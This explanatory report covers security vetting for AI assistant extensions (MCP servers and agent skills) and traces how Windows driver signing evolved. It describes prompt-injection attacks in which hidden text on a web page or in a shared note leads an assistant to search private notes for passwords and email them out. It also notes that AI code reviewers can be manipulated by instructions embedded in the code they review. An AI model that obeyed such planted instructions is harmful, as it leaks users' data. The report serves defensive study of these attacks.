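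Scanners also miss real flaws. For *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) collected 32 publicly confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers and tested four existing analysis tools on them. The tools found 1, 8, 10 and 11 of them. One reason is that general-purpose tools often don't recognise where a request from an AI model enters the server's code, so they can't trace what happens to it. The team built its own tool to address this, and it found 30. Because the same team also assembled the test set, the tool might do less well on a different one.

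The team then ran its tool on 15,452 real repositories, and it reported 549 possible problems. The researchers rejected 216 in a first review, many because the tool had wrongly assumed that an outsider could control which address the server contacted. After further checks, they confirmed 118 flaws in 87 servers. To confirm them, someone who knew the subject well had to read hundreds of reports.

Finding deliberate attacks takes even more work, because it involves judging the author's intentions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, arrived at the count of 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in stages:

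| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| The team collected the skills from two registries | 98,380 |
| Software matched a skill's code or instructions to a warning pattern | 4,287 |
| The skill did something suspicious when the team ran it | 762 |
| Two researchers examined it and confirmed an attack | 157 |

The team ran each of the 4,287 candidates in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys as bait. A skill that sent the bait to an outside address very likely did so on purpose. Two researchers then read the code and activity logs of all 762 suspicious skills and compared each skill's behavior with its author's description. The warning patterns alone were a poor guide, since only about one match in 27 led to a confirmed attack. Legitimate skills often read passwords or contact outside services because their tasks require it.

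The registries removed all 157 skills after the team reported them, but the team probably missed others. It did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and it stopped each run after 60 seconds. A malicious skill that waited longer, or acted only on a particular kind of request, could have gone unnoticed.

Other hand-checked counts are incomplete for similar reasons. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, most or all from an older copy of ClawHub, but for lack of time did not examine everything its scanner flagged. It also counted copies of a skill separately if attackers had published them under different names, so there were fewer than 76 distinct attacks.

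*MalSkills* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that registries' own scanners miss attacks. It flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, a much better rate than simple warning patterns achieve. Of the confirmed skills, 262 were in three registries that already scanned their listings or claimed to check them, including ClawHub. Nobody had previously disclosed these skills. We can't calculate a miss rate from this because the registries don't report how many malicious skills their scanners had already blocked.

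Some attacks would also pass a test that checks only whether the extension works. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that routed users' requests, including details of their investments, through a server the attacker controlled. If the skill returned the right answers, a reviewer would have to watch where the data went to catch the attack.

### Why most alarms are false when bad extensions are rare

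Even a scanner much better than these would raise mostly false alarms on a large registry. If ClawHub's figure of 206 malicious skills among 67,453 is exactly right, a scanner that catches 90% of bad skills and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would flag about 185 bad skills and about 3,360 good ones. Both rates are invented, and the 90% is generous compared with most of the results above.

The scanner catches 90% of the 206 bad skills, or about 185, and misses the other 21. It also wrongly flags 5% of the registry's 67,247 good skills, or about 3,362. In total it raises about 3,547 alarms, of which roughly one in 20 is correct. The registry has about 326 good skills for every bad one, so even a small error rate on the good skills produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

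The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common bad skills are. In the early ClawHavoc audit, where about 12% of the skills were malicious, 71% of the same scanner's alarms would have been correct. A scanner tested during an attack could therefore look much more precise than it would on an ordinary day.

A registry could also run two such scanners. The table assumes, unrealistically, that their mistakes are unrelated:

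| Registry and rule | Bad skills caught | Bad skills missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206 bad in 67,453, one scanner | 185 | 21 | 3,362 | 5% |
| The same registry, alarm only if both scanners flag the skill | 167 | 39 | 168 | 50% |
| The same registry, alarm if either scanner flags the skill | 204 | 2 | 6,557 | 3% |
| 341 bad in 2,857, one scanner | 307 | 34 | 126 | 71% |

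Requiring two flags almost removes the false alarms but lets nearly twice as many bad skills through. Accepting either flag catches more bad skills but raises more false alarms. If the scanners look for different things, as they did on ClawHub, requiring both to agree would be a bad choice. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub called malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 but SkillSpector flagged only 14, so all three scanners can have agreed on at most 14.

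The real scanners on ClawHub show the same problem. If we accept the registry's verdicts, 150 of VirusTotal's 5,225 flags (2.9%) were on malicious skills. The share was 0.6% for static analysis and 0.04% for NVIDIA's SkillSpector, though this measure is unfair to SkillSpector, which reports risky designs as well as attacks.

If a registry automatically removed every flagged skill, it would punish about 18 honest publishers for each attacker. Checking all 3,547 alarms by hand, at half an hour each, would take one person about a year. By then many of the skills would have changed and thousands of new ones would have arrived. A registry can reduce this work by first running the flagged skills in an isolated environment, as Liu and colleagues did, and sending only those that behave suspiciously to a person.

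In this example, a clean result is more informative than an alarm. Before the scan, a skill picked at random had about a one in 330 chance of being bad. Among the roughly 63,900 skills that passed, the chance was about one in 3,100, which is nine or ten times lower.

That improvement holds only if attackers don't respond to the scanner. Many scanners are public, so an attacker can test a skill privately and keep changing it until it passes. The 90% figure would then apply only to attackers who don't do this. The average also doesn't measure how much damage the remaining skills could do. One well-made malicious skill with many users could do more damage than the other 20 combined.

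### Harm from tools that are safe on their own

Even a perfect scanner would miss some attacks if it checked extensions one at a time. Suppose a user has the notes connector, a tool that reads web pages and a tool that sends email. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains hidden instructions to search the notes for passwords and email them to a stranger.

Researchers have begun to sort tools by the part they could play in an attack that steals private data. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) searched 1,360 MCP servers for tools that bring in outside content or expose private data. The attacker also needs a way to send the data out, such as email. An assistant that lacks any one of these three capabilities is much harder to exploit in this way.

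A similar pattern can arise inside a single server, where software can sometimes find it. Hou and colleagues assumed that the server's publisher was honest and that the attacker could only send requests or write content that the server would later read. They traced data from requests to sensitive operations and from outside content to the answers the model receives. In one server for managing applications across many computers, text from an application's log could influence a later tool call, so someone who could write to the log could affect what the agent did next. Eight of the 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in their test involved content returned by a tool that contributed to a later harmful request.

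Code analysis can find such a route when both ends are in the same program. But when the notes company makes `search` and another firm makes the email tool, neither firm's code contains the route. It exists only in the user's chat, when the model makes the second call, so a scanner could read all the code in both programs and still miss it.

Testing every combination in advance would be impractical. The official MCP registry had 24,135 servers in August, which makes about 291 million pairs, and an attack may need three tools. Sorting each tool by its role is more manageable. *Parasites in the Toolchain* reports 71 hours of manual checks on what the tools could do and another 143 hours of checks with the tools running, or a little over nine minutes per server. An AI application could use these classifications to detect when a user's set of tools includes all three roles. According to *When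 MCP Servers Attack*, mcp-scan already looks for "toxic flows" as well as poisoned descriptions.

Warnings about combinations of tools have the same base-rate problem. An assistant that can read the web, search notes and send email is an ordinary office setup, and nearly everyone who has one uses it innocently. If the application warned about every such combination, users would soon ignore the warnings. It could instead wait until the model tries to send something, then show the user the recipient and the full message. Like OpenAI's limits on the inputs a tool accepts, this control doesn't require anyone to know in advance which combination an attacker will use.

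A tool's role isn't always easy to assign. `search` looks like a tool that only exposes private data, but it also brings in text written by outsiders if other people can share notes with the user. An email connector can play all three roles, because it reads messages from strangers, has access to private correspondence and can send replies. A reviewer could test that connector alone by sending its account a hostile message and seeing what the assistant does. To test tools from different publishers together, the reviewer needs the set of tools that a particular user has connected.

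## Changes after approval, signatures and withdrawal

A review covers an extension as it was when the reviewer examined it. Afterwards, publishers fix bugs, add tools, switch hosting companies and occasionally turn malicious. Whether a platform detects such a change depends on what it approved, which can range from one exact file to a company's name.

### What an approval is attached to

Suppose the notes company passes a review on Monday and changes something on Tuesday. The platform can detect the change only by comparing the extension with something it recorded on Monday:

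| The platform recorded | Changes it can detect | Changes it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| A file's hash | Any change to the file, even a corrected spelling | Changes to the services the file contacts when it runs |
| A source commit (a saved snapshot of the code) | Any change to the code in the repository | Changes to software that the program downloads from elsewhere |
| The tool definitions | New, deleted or rewritten tools | Changes to the code behind the tools |
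| The server's web address | A move to a different address | New code, or a new owner, at the same address |
| The publisher's name | Publication under another name | Anything the publisher does under its own name |

Tying approval to a hash is the strictest option, but a hash can't distinguish a corrected spelling from a new routine that steals passwords, so someone has to examine every change. Approval tied to the publisher's name needs no upkeep, but it protects users only as long as the publisher stays honest and nobody breaks into its account.

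The platform can record only the remote notes connector's tool definitions, address and name, none of which covers the code that handles customers' notes.

Even a file that hasn't changed can start to behave differently. *ProbeID* reports that 7 of 59 tools changed their responses during eleven weeks of tests on fixed versions of real MCP servers. Three of the seven changed after the team reinstalled the same versions, possibly because reinstalling brought in newer copies of other software. In July 2024, a new data file from the security company CrowdStrike made its certified driver crash millions of Windows computers.

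### How often extensions change

Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry with more than one published version, and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address at some point. In 40.6% of the servers, at least one change left every identifier the same, so a user who knew the server by name would have had no sign of it. Many of these edits were surely harmless, since any rewording of a description counted. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review done at publication would often have been out of date within a day.

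Servers with these silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity alert in Kraishan's scan. This is only a correlation, and Kraishan suggests careless development may explain both. The changes could still be a useful warning sign, because a registry can detect them without reading any code.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found a slower rate of change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description. The two results are compatible because Bharti included servers that had never published a second version and measured changes over a month, while Kraishan looked back over each server's entire history.

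Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that change most, as a registry with few reviewers might do, works badly. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed in the next period. Only 5% of servers had ever changed their description before, so there was little history for ranking the rest. About half of all description changes came from servers too new to have a history.

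Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and sweeping the whole registry at regular intervals. The rechecks would be manageable, since the registry had about 39 changed descriptions a day, roughly a fifth as many as the 195 new entries it gained each day over the summer.

Neither researcher could see changes to the tools themselves. The registry stores a description of each server, limited to 100 characters, but not the tool definitions that the model reads. The notes company could rewrite the definition of `search` without altering its registry entry.

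### How OpenAI handles changes to a live connector

OpenAI does compare tool definitions. After a plugin goes live, OpenAI regularly fetches the current definitions from the publisher's server and compares them with the ones it published. It calls this continuous review, and explains it with an example that fits the notes connector well. Suppose the connector launched with only `search` and `archive_note`, and the notes company then makes three changes:

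| What the notes company does | What OpenAI does | What users have in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes `archive_note` | Removes it from the published list at the next scan, without further checks | The old tool, which may fail if they use it before the scan |
| Adds `create_note` | Runs automated checks before publishing it | No way to create notes |
| Lets `search` accept a folder name | Keeps the old definition until the new one passes the checks | A search that can't be limited to one folder |

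Each tool can pass separately, so `create_note` might become available while OpenAI holds back the change to `search`. An unfinished check never counts as a pass, even if it has found nothing wrong. During the delay, ChatGPT keeps sending search requests without a folder name, so the notes company's server must still be able to answer them.

This helps defend against tool poisoning. If someone added hidden instructions to the description of `search`, users would keep the old description unless the new one passed OpenAI's checks. The protection depends on how well those checks detect hidden instructions, and scanners have a mixed record at this.

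OpenAI tells publishers that it "retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation". When the notes company changes the code on its server, the change reaches users immediately. If `search` began to keep a copy of every query, its name, description and inputs could all stay the same, and the next scan would detect no change. Continuous review also does not cover the text that `search` returns to the model, so hidden instructions in a shared note would not trigger a new check.

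Apart from OpenAI not having the code, a good reason to let server changes through is that some fixes are urgent. If the notes company found that it had forgotten to require a login, it should fix the mistake within minutes. OpenAI gives no estimate of how long it takes to review an update, and customers' notes would be exposed until the fix was approved.

OpenAI is stricter about where a server runs. A publisher who wants to move an existing plugin to a different host has to submit a new plugin. This rule would prevent the kind of move that Kraishan found in 370 servers. But it wouldn't reveal that the notes company had been sold, or that its address now led to someone else's machines.

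Anthropic warned users of its directory in June 2026 that a connector's developer controls the tools and "can change them at any time", and advised them to monitor connectors for unexpected changes in behaviour. This is hard to do, because a person who asks Claude for notes about a roof repair sees the answer but has little reason to look at the tool definitions and can't see what the server did with the query. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls the wider problem a "rug pull", in which a server becomes malicious after users have come to trust it. It reported in March that MCP applications didn't alert users when a tool's definition changed.

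### An email tool that turned malicious

This weakness is older than MCP, since the 2021 analysis of 90,194 Alexa skills had already found it in Amazon's approvals.

In September 2025, a developer exploited a similar gap in `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The server let AI assistants send email through the Postmark email service. According to Koi Security, the firm that discovered the attack, every version up to 1.0.15 worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email.

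ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September. Koi's report came out on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the public warning came eight days after the attack began. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. That figure probably overstates the number of victims, since it seems to include the harmless versions and one person can download a package many times.

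The developer had also copied the npm package from a legitimate project and added the extra line. SC Media notes that the original, which has the same name, belongs to Postmark's owner, ActiveCampaign.

No platform had certified this package, so the case doesn't show a certifier failing. But a reviewer who had read any of the earlier versions would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious line wasn't there yet. Approval would have helped only if it applied to one exact version. A business that had kept its installation at version 1.0.15 would never have received the malicious line. A platform that had recorded the tool definitions would probably have noticed nothing, because sending a hidden copy doesn't require a new tool or description.

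### Pinned code and signed packages

Fixing an extension to one exact version is called pinning. Docker (2025), whose software packages programs so that they run the same way on any computer, introduced pinning for its catalogue of MCP servers in December 2025. For each local server it builds itself, Docker records the exact source commit instead of a label such as "latest", which points to whatever code the developer uploaded most recently. A developer can also delete a version tag and recreate it for different code, but a commit's identifier depends on its contents, so different code always has a different identifier. Docker also signs the packages it builds, and users can check both the signature and the commit.

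Docker has to keep its pins up to date so that users aren't stuck with old flaws. Every night, its software looks for newer commits and opens a request to update the pin. AI agents then read the changes and write a report with a risk level. A critical finding blocks the update, while high and medium findings produce a warning. At launch, people still read every report, although Docker hoped to approve most updates automatically.

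Reviewing only what has changed is much easier than reviewing a whole program. A reviewer who compared the last harmless version of `postmark-mcp` with the next one would have had just one suspicious line to read. Large updates are harder to review, such as the one in Docker's sample report, which covers 23 commits that reorganised folders, added packages and changed permissions.

The AI reviewers are a weak point, because the code they read may contain instructions meant to manipulate them. To limit the damage, Docker runs them without internet access or passwords and prevents them from changing the code under review. A manipulated reviewer could still write a favourable report on malicious code, which is a good reason to keep people involved. Docker said that its scans had found several real flaws but nothing malicious.

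Pinning helps least with a local program that only forwards requests to the notes company's server, because the code that matters runs elsewhere.

A validly signed tool can still leak data. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed tool for reading text in documents. It did its advertised job, but it also hid confidential data from earlier calls in requests to a permitted service. They tested it against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts the files and internet addresses a tool can reach. The defence blocked a separate attempt to send data to an unlisted address, but missed the hidden leak every time. Each setup had only three trials, but the result is unlikely to be a fluke because the defence restricts where a tool can send data, not what data it sends.

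Aun and colleagues propose a system that runs every call in fresh copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination is allowed to have. Malicious code can still run, but it has no secret data to pass on. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with planted test data, while the alternatives they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs.

The approach needs someone to label the data and decide who may see it, which a bank might do but most people at home won't. It also deals only with leaks, not with harmful commands sent to a permitted service. It might therefore miss an attack like `postmark-mcp`, where the email service was allowed to see the email and the harm came from asking it to deliver an extra copy.

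### Fixed lists of tools

An AI application can also refuse any tool that its operator hasn't approved, even if the server offers it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes such a system, which Metere built for Enclawed, a company that makes software for running agents. A server publishes a short signed statement that identifies its publisher and the most sensitive level of data it is cleared to handle. Before connecting, the application checks the signature against a list of signers the operator trusts. The operator also lists the tools that the agent may call on that server.

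A bank could use this system to let its agent call only `search`. If malicious instructions in a note led the model to request `archive_note`, the application would block the request before sending anything to the notes company. If the company later introduced a `delete_all_notes` tool, the bank's agent couldn't call it until someone at the bank added it to the list of allowed tools.

Metere had a language model generate 27,025 distinct tool names designed to get past the list, such as names with invisible characters. The system refused them all, as one would expect from a rule that accepts only exact matches. This is good evidence that the list works, but it doesn't show whether the tools on it are safe.

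If the notes company changes what `search` does, the name still matches and the call goes through. Metere says the check establishes trust only at the moment of admission, and he leaves later changes to separate monitoring software. His system also depends on publishers taking part. Google's Gmail server doesn't publish a signed statement, so Enclawed uses a list it signed itself. In the open edition, a server that fails the check only causes a warning.

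*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that would catch some of these changes. An agent receives a certificate containing a hash of its entire set of tools. Each time the agent requests access, a verifier recomputes the hash. If any tool has changed, the hashes don't match and the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises it again.

What the certificate covers depends on what goes into the hash. Zhou includes the source code of open-source tools, but for a closed-source tool like the notes connector, he can include only public information such as its name, version and interface. The notes company could therefore change its code without invalidating the certificate, as it could under OpenAI's continuous review.

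Frequent reauthorisation would also be a burden. Bharti's figure suggests that a server in the official registry has an 11.9% chance of changing its entry in a given month. If an agent uses ten servers picked at random from the registry, and their entries change independently, the chance that at least one changes in a month is 1 − (1 − 0.119)¹⁰, or about 72%. Registry entries and tools don't always change together, so the rate for tools could be higher or lower. But someone who has to approve the same agent again most months may soon start clicking through without reading.

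### Permissions that last for one call

The hardest change to detect is a change in the code on a publisher's own machines. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, try to detect it by checking the server's software just before each risky call. They rely on remote attestation, in which a computer produces signed evidence about the software it is running. If the notes company used their system, a request to archive a note would go through four steps:

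1. The AI application specifies the tool, the note and any limits on the request.
2. A verifier examines fresh evidence about the program running on the notes company's server.
3. If the program is the expected one, an issuer grants a short-lived permission for this call, tied to that program and to the application making the request.
4. A gate in front of the notes server checks the permission, and only then lets the request through.

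In a simulation, Ding and colleagues tried six types of attack on agents' tool calls. An ordinary login blocked none of them, even when combined with a single check of the server at the start of the connection. The full system blocked all six and slowed calls only slightly, with 95% of normal requests finishing within 15.34 milliseconds instead of 12.20.

The evidence has to be very recent. The team also simulated attacks in which the server's software changed between the check and the call. When the system accepted evidence up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked all of these attacks. At 500 milliseconds it blocked 60%, and at five seconds none. A weekly or even hourly check couldn't offer this protection.

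The system works only if the publisher runs the gate and makes sure that no request can go around it, so a dishonest notes company that controlled its whole network could defeat it. Ding and colleagues also simulated most of the attestation, and they present the results as evidence that the system is feasible, not that it is ready for real use. More fundamentally, someone has to decide which program is the expected one. If the program that the notes company registered already copied people's queries, the system would just confirm that the same program was still running. A certifier would have to examine the code first, and the three big directories don't ask to see it.

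### Testing the tool again

A reviewer that can't see a tool's code can still repeat the tests it ran at approval. In *ProbeID*, the researchers send a tool many valid requests at approval and store its answers. Later they resend a random selection of those requests, remove details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and refuse to approve the tool if the new answers differ too much from the stored ones.

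For the notes connector, a platform could keep a test account with 50 fixed notes and run the same searches every day. It would then notice if a search for "roof" also started returning an advertisement. When the researchers added such checks to an agent using tools that had been swapped for altered ones, the number of tasks affected by bad data fell from 15 of 16 to 9.

In the agent study, two altered tools passed every time because none of the stored requests triggered the changed behaviour. Repeated testing also can't detect a leak that leaves the answers the same. The malicious `postmark-mcp` could have sent each test email as requested, reported success and also sent the hidden copy. To catch that, the tester would have to watch where the messages went, as researchers do when they run suspicious skills with fake passwords. Tools that remember earlier requests are even harder to test,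 because their answers can legitimately differ from one day to the next.

### Withdrawing an approval

Once someone discovers a harmful change, the platform has to stop people from using the extension. The notes company could delete its plugin from ChatGPT and Codex through OpenAI's submission portal. OpenAI can also remove the plugin from its directory without notice, though the company could appeal. Users can report a plugin as harmful, but OpenAI decides what to do about it.

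Removing a connector from Anthropic's directory has less effect, because a user who still has its address can add it again as a custom connector.

Withdrawing a local extension does not remove the copies already on people's machines. The developer of `postmark-mcp` deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but existing installations kept working, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) told users to uninstall the package, replace any passwords or keys they had sent through it, and search their email logs for hidden copies of messages. Each victim had to hear about the attack and do this alone. Microsoft, by contrast, can make Windows refuse to load a driver whose approval it has withdrawn.

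The time during which users are exposed has several parts. The platform has to detect the change, decide that it is harmful, remove the listing and, ideally, stop the copies already in use. The wait for detection is easy to estimate for changes that a scan can recognise. If scans happen at fixed intervals and a change comes at a random moment, the average wait is half the interval:

| Time between scans | Average wait | Longest wait | Searches exposed on average, at 5,000 a day |
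|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | About 100 |
| One day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 2,500 |
| One week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 17,500 |

An attacker who knew the schedule, though, could make a change just after a scan, so that the wait for the next one would be almost the full interval. A platform can make this harder by scanning at unpredictable times.

Scanning definitions more often doesn't help when a remote server's code changes, because the scans don't detect the change. The exposure lasts until someone notices it another way, such as when a customer finds private notes where they shouldn't be.

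Approvals that expire on their own partly solve this problem, since the platform doesn't have to reach every user to end them. Ding and colleagues' permissions expire almost at once, so a verifier could stop new risky calls by refusing to issue more. If a certificate lasts a year, a customer could keep relying on a withdrawn approval for up to a year unless the application also checked for withdrawals. Metere's system can reject a signer whose key has expired, but it has no online way yet to announce that an unexpired key has been stolen.

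## How Windows came to certify kernel drivers

Microsoft has more control over drivers than AI companies have over most extensions. A driver is a program that lets an operating system use a device, such as a printer or a graphics card. Many drivers run in the kernel, and Windows has to load a kernel driver's file before its code can run, so Microsoft can make Windows require a signature before loading it. Since the early 2000s, Microsoft has repeatedly changed what a company must do to get a signature and what the signature is supposed to prevent.

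### Why one bad driver matters

When an ordinary program such as a word processor fails, Windows can close it and keep everything else running. A kernel driver shares memory with the core of the operating system, so a driver that writes to the wrong place can corrupt data the whole computer depends on. Windows then crashes on purpose to avoid corrupting more data.

Drivers caused 85% of recently reported failures in Windows XP, according to *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* by Swift, Bershad and Levy. The figure comes from a 2003 source and covers only reported failures, so the true share may have been different. Windows XP computers used more than 35,000 drivers in over 120,000 versions. Many driver developers had much less kernel programming experience than the people who built the operating system, and nobody could test every combination of drivers.

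Swift and his co-authors built Nooks to contain the damage from driver bugs. It ran each Linux driver in a restricted area of memory, so that a stray write couldn't reach the rest of the kernel. When the team tested it by adding bugs to drivers, Nooks recovered automatically from 99% of the faults that would otherwise have crashed Linux. But the team assumed that drivers were buggy, not malicious, and acknowledged that malicious code could easily get around Nooks.

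Microsoft's certification scheme began with a similar assumption, but its aim was to find the bugs before a driver reached users.

### Tests for quality

Microsoft's early tests came from its Windows Hardware Quality Labs (WHQL). For many years, a software company could get Microsoft's signature on a driver only by submitting it with a record of having passed the right WHQL tests, according to *Back Doors for Cross-Signed Drivers*, a history of the rules by the independent programmer Geoff Chappell. Only Microsoft had the signing key, and Chappell thinks the signature gave some assurance of a driver's quality. Microsoft also ran logo tests, which let hardware makers advertise that their products worked with Windows.

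A driver had to pass Microsoft's tests to get a WHQL signature, but Microsoft hadn't yet written tests for many types of driver. Companies that made those types couldn't get a signature, however good their work was.

### Vouching for the publisher

In the early 2000s Microsoft introduced cross-signing, which gave these companies another way to sign. It worked in four steps:

1. Microsoft vetted a certificate authority, a business that checks identities and issues digital certificates, and gave it a "cross-certificate".
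2. The authority checked a driver company's identity and issued it a certificate for signing software.
3. The company signed the driver on its own computers and attached the cross-certificate.
4. Windows checked that the chain of certificates led back to Microsoft.

A contributor to *Question regarding Deprecation of Software Publisher Certificates?*, a thread on a forum for driver developers, explains that the authority trusts the company and Microsoft trusts the authority. Under this arrangement, Microsoft never had to see the driver.

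Cross-signing was also weaker proof of identity than it looked. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Microsoft's announcement of its latest policy, Waxman (2026) admits that some authorities vetted companies more carefully than others. Each company also had to guard its own signing key, and thieves stole some of these keys.

With the 64-bit versions of Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007, Microsoft made signatures compulsory for kernel drivers, and Windows would no longer load unsigned ones. A company's own signature was enough, as Microsoft's *Kernel-Mode Code Signing Requirements* explains. This first compulsory rule therefore required proof of who had made a driver, but the driver didn't have to pass any WHQL tests. On 32-bit versions, Microsoft applied the rule only to drivers that load at start-up and those that handle protected media.

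### Microsoft takes over the signing

In April 2015 Microsoft announced that companies would have to submit every new kernel driver for Windows 10 to Microsoft for signing. In July 2016, Microsoft (2016) acknowledged that the rule had "remained only a policy statement" because neither the technology nor the industry had been ready. It said Windows would enforce the rule on new installations of version 1607, that year's update. Chappell disputes part of this account, saying that the first release of Windows 10 already behaved almost the same way and that Microsoft relaxed the check in the next release.

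Even in version 1607, Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* allowed cross-signed drivers in three cases:

- The user had upgraded the computer from an earlier version of Windows.
- The user had turned off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the computer.
- The driver's signing certificate dated from before 29 July 2015.

Microsoft also chose not to block drivers that a computer needed in order to start, since a strict rule could have left some computers unable to start. These concessions kept old hardware working, but attackers later exploited some of them.

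Under the new system, Microsoft rather than the driver company put the final signature on a driver. The company now needed an Extended Validation certificate, which is more expensive and requires a stricter identity check, but used it only to register and to sign the package it sent to Microsoft. Someone who stole a company's key could no longer sign a new driver for these computers themselves, and would have to submit it to Microsoft under the company's name.

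Cross-signing ended for new drivers in 2021, when most of the cross-certificates expired. Microsoft's *Deprecation of Software Publisher Certificates, Commercial Release Certificates, and Commercial Test Certificates* lists expiry dates from February to April of that year, although a warning on the same page gives July. Microsoft then became the only source of signatures for new production kernel drivers. A company needs a new signature every time it rebuilds a driver for release, even to correct one line.

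Microsoft had closed the old route to new drivers, but the expiry had much less effect on drivers already in use. A cross-signed driver kept working if its signature was timestamped before the certificate expired.

### The two routes today

A company that wants Microsoft's signature can choose between full certification and attestation signing. Both run through the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program (WHCP), the successor to the WHQL scheme, and both require an Extended Validation certificate.

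For full certification, the company downloads the Hardware Lab Kit, Microsoft's collection of tests, for each version of Windows it wants to support. It runs the tests on its own equipment with that version installed, merges the logs into one file, and uploads the file with the driver. The tests cover areas including reliability, security, power use and performance, and a full run can take days or weeks. Before signing the driver, Microsoft checks the company's identity, scans the driver for malware and examines the test results. Microsoft's published steps don't include running the tests again.

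For attestation signing, the company puts the driver, its installation file and some debugging information into a compressed package, signs the package and uploads it. It doesn't have to send any test results, but according to Microsoft, it affirms that it has completely tested the driver, that the driver won't stop other products from working, and that it will monitor the driver and fix any problems.

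Microsoft doesn't seem to check developers' claims that they have tested their drivers. A developer called eli (2021), in *Attestation signing of Windows device driver*, reported that Microsoft typically returned a signed driver about ten minutes after he uploaded it. He declared which versions of Windows he had tested the driver on by ticking them. As an experiment, he ticked only one 64-bit version for a package that also contained a 32-bit driver, and Microsoft signed both. This is one person's experience from five years ago, but Amazon relied on similar declarations for its Alexa skills.

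| | Cross-signing, for new drivers until 2021 | Attestation signing | Full certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the driver | The company that made it | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Who checks the company's identity | A certificate authority | A certificate authority under stricter rules, then Microsoft | A certificate authority under stricter rules, then Microsoft |
| Evidence about the driver | None | The company's statement that it tested the driver | Results from Microsoft's tests and a malware scan |
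| What the signature tells a user | An identified company signed the driver, unless someone stole its key | An identified company submitted the driver and vouches for it | An identified company submitted the driver, it passed the tests, and the scan found no known malware |

It is unclear whether a malware scan also belongs in the attestation column. Waxman writes that the programme scans all driver submissions, but Microsoft's step-by-step guide, *Attestation sign Windows drivers*, doesn't mention a scan.

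According to Microsoft's documentation, attestation signing gives "no assurances about compatibility or functionality". A user would struggle to discover this, because the two Microsoft signatures work the same way on desktop versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Support policy for third-party, kernel-level software* explains that users can tell them apart by opening the driver file's properties, going through several windows to the certificate's details, and looking for the words "Windows Hardware Driver Attested Verification". The maker's name is also hard to find. Eli found it only in an obscure field of the signature, and wrote that there was otherwise almost no trace that the driver hadn't come from Microsoft.

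The names add to the confusion. Chappell points out that Microsoft sometimes uses the term "WHQL signature" for both kinds, although developers had learned over a decade to associate it with testing. AnandTech's *Examining Windows 10 Anniversary Update's Driver Signing Enforcement Policy* (2016) also noted that signing untested drivers blurred what counted as WHQL.

Microsoft has a good reason to offer a fast route, since users of a driver with a serious flaw may not be able to wait weeks for a repaired version to pass every test. Microsoft's support staff therefore treat a driver as fully tested if its developer recently submitted test results for it and then used attestation to release one urgent fix, because they consider a single fix unlikely to cause a new problem. That is probably true of most fixes, but the CrowdStrike crash in 2024 began with a single new data file.

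Microsoft has gradually narrowed the attestation route. Since 2016, its server versions of Windows have accepted new drivers only if they passed the tests. In March 2023, *Updated Attestation Signed Driver Publication Requirements* (Garrettd, 2023) announced that Microsoft would no longer distribute attestation-signed drivers to the general public through Windows Update. The same rule covered firmware from December. Microsoft now describes attestation as a route for testing only. But the 2023 change didn't affect how Windows treats an attestation-signed driver once it is on a computer, so a company could still offer one on its own website.

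### The April 2026 policy

In March 2026, nearly five years after the last of Microsoft's 2021 expiry dates, Waxman announced that Windows would stop trusting cross-signed drivers by default. The policy arrived with the April update for Windows 11 (version 24H2 and later) and Windows Server 2025. When it is active, the kernel loads only drivers that Microsoft signed through the compatibility programme and drivers on a list of exceptions.

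Windows first runs the policy in an evaluation mode, in which it records drivers that break the rule but still lets them load. Enforcement begins after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on a server) without such a driver loading. If one loads, Windows resets both counters to zero, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*.

Suppose an office computer runs for eight hours each working day and has an old scanner. The scanner's cross-signed driver isn't on the list of exceptions and loads only when someone plugs the scanner in. If the staff use the scanner every week, the computer runs for at most about 40 hours between uses, so Windows never enforces the policy and the scanner keeps working. If they use it once a month, the computer reaches 100 hours on the thirteenth working day. If it has also restarted three times, Windows begins to enforce the policy, and the scanner doesn't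 work the next time someone needs it.

Evaluation mode doesn't protect people who use old drivers very rarely, though Waxman presents it as protection for occasional users. It also leaves some computers without the new defence, because Windows turns the policy on only where it wouldn't have blocked anything recently. A computer that regularly loads one untrusted driver therefore stays open to other untrusted drivers. The counters reset whether the driver belongs to a harmless old scanner or to an intruder.

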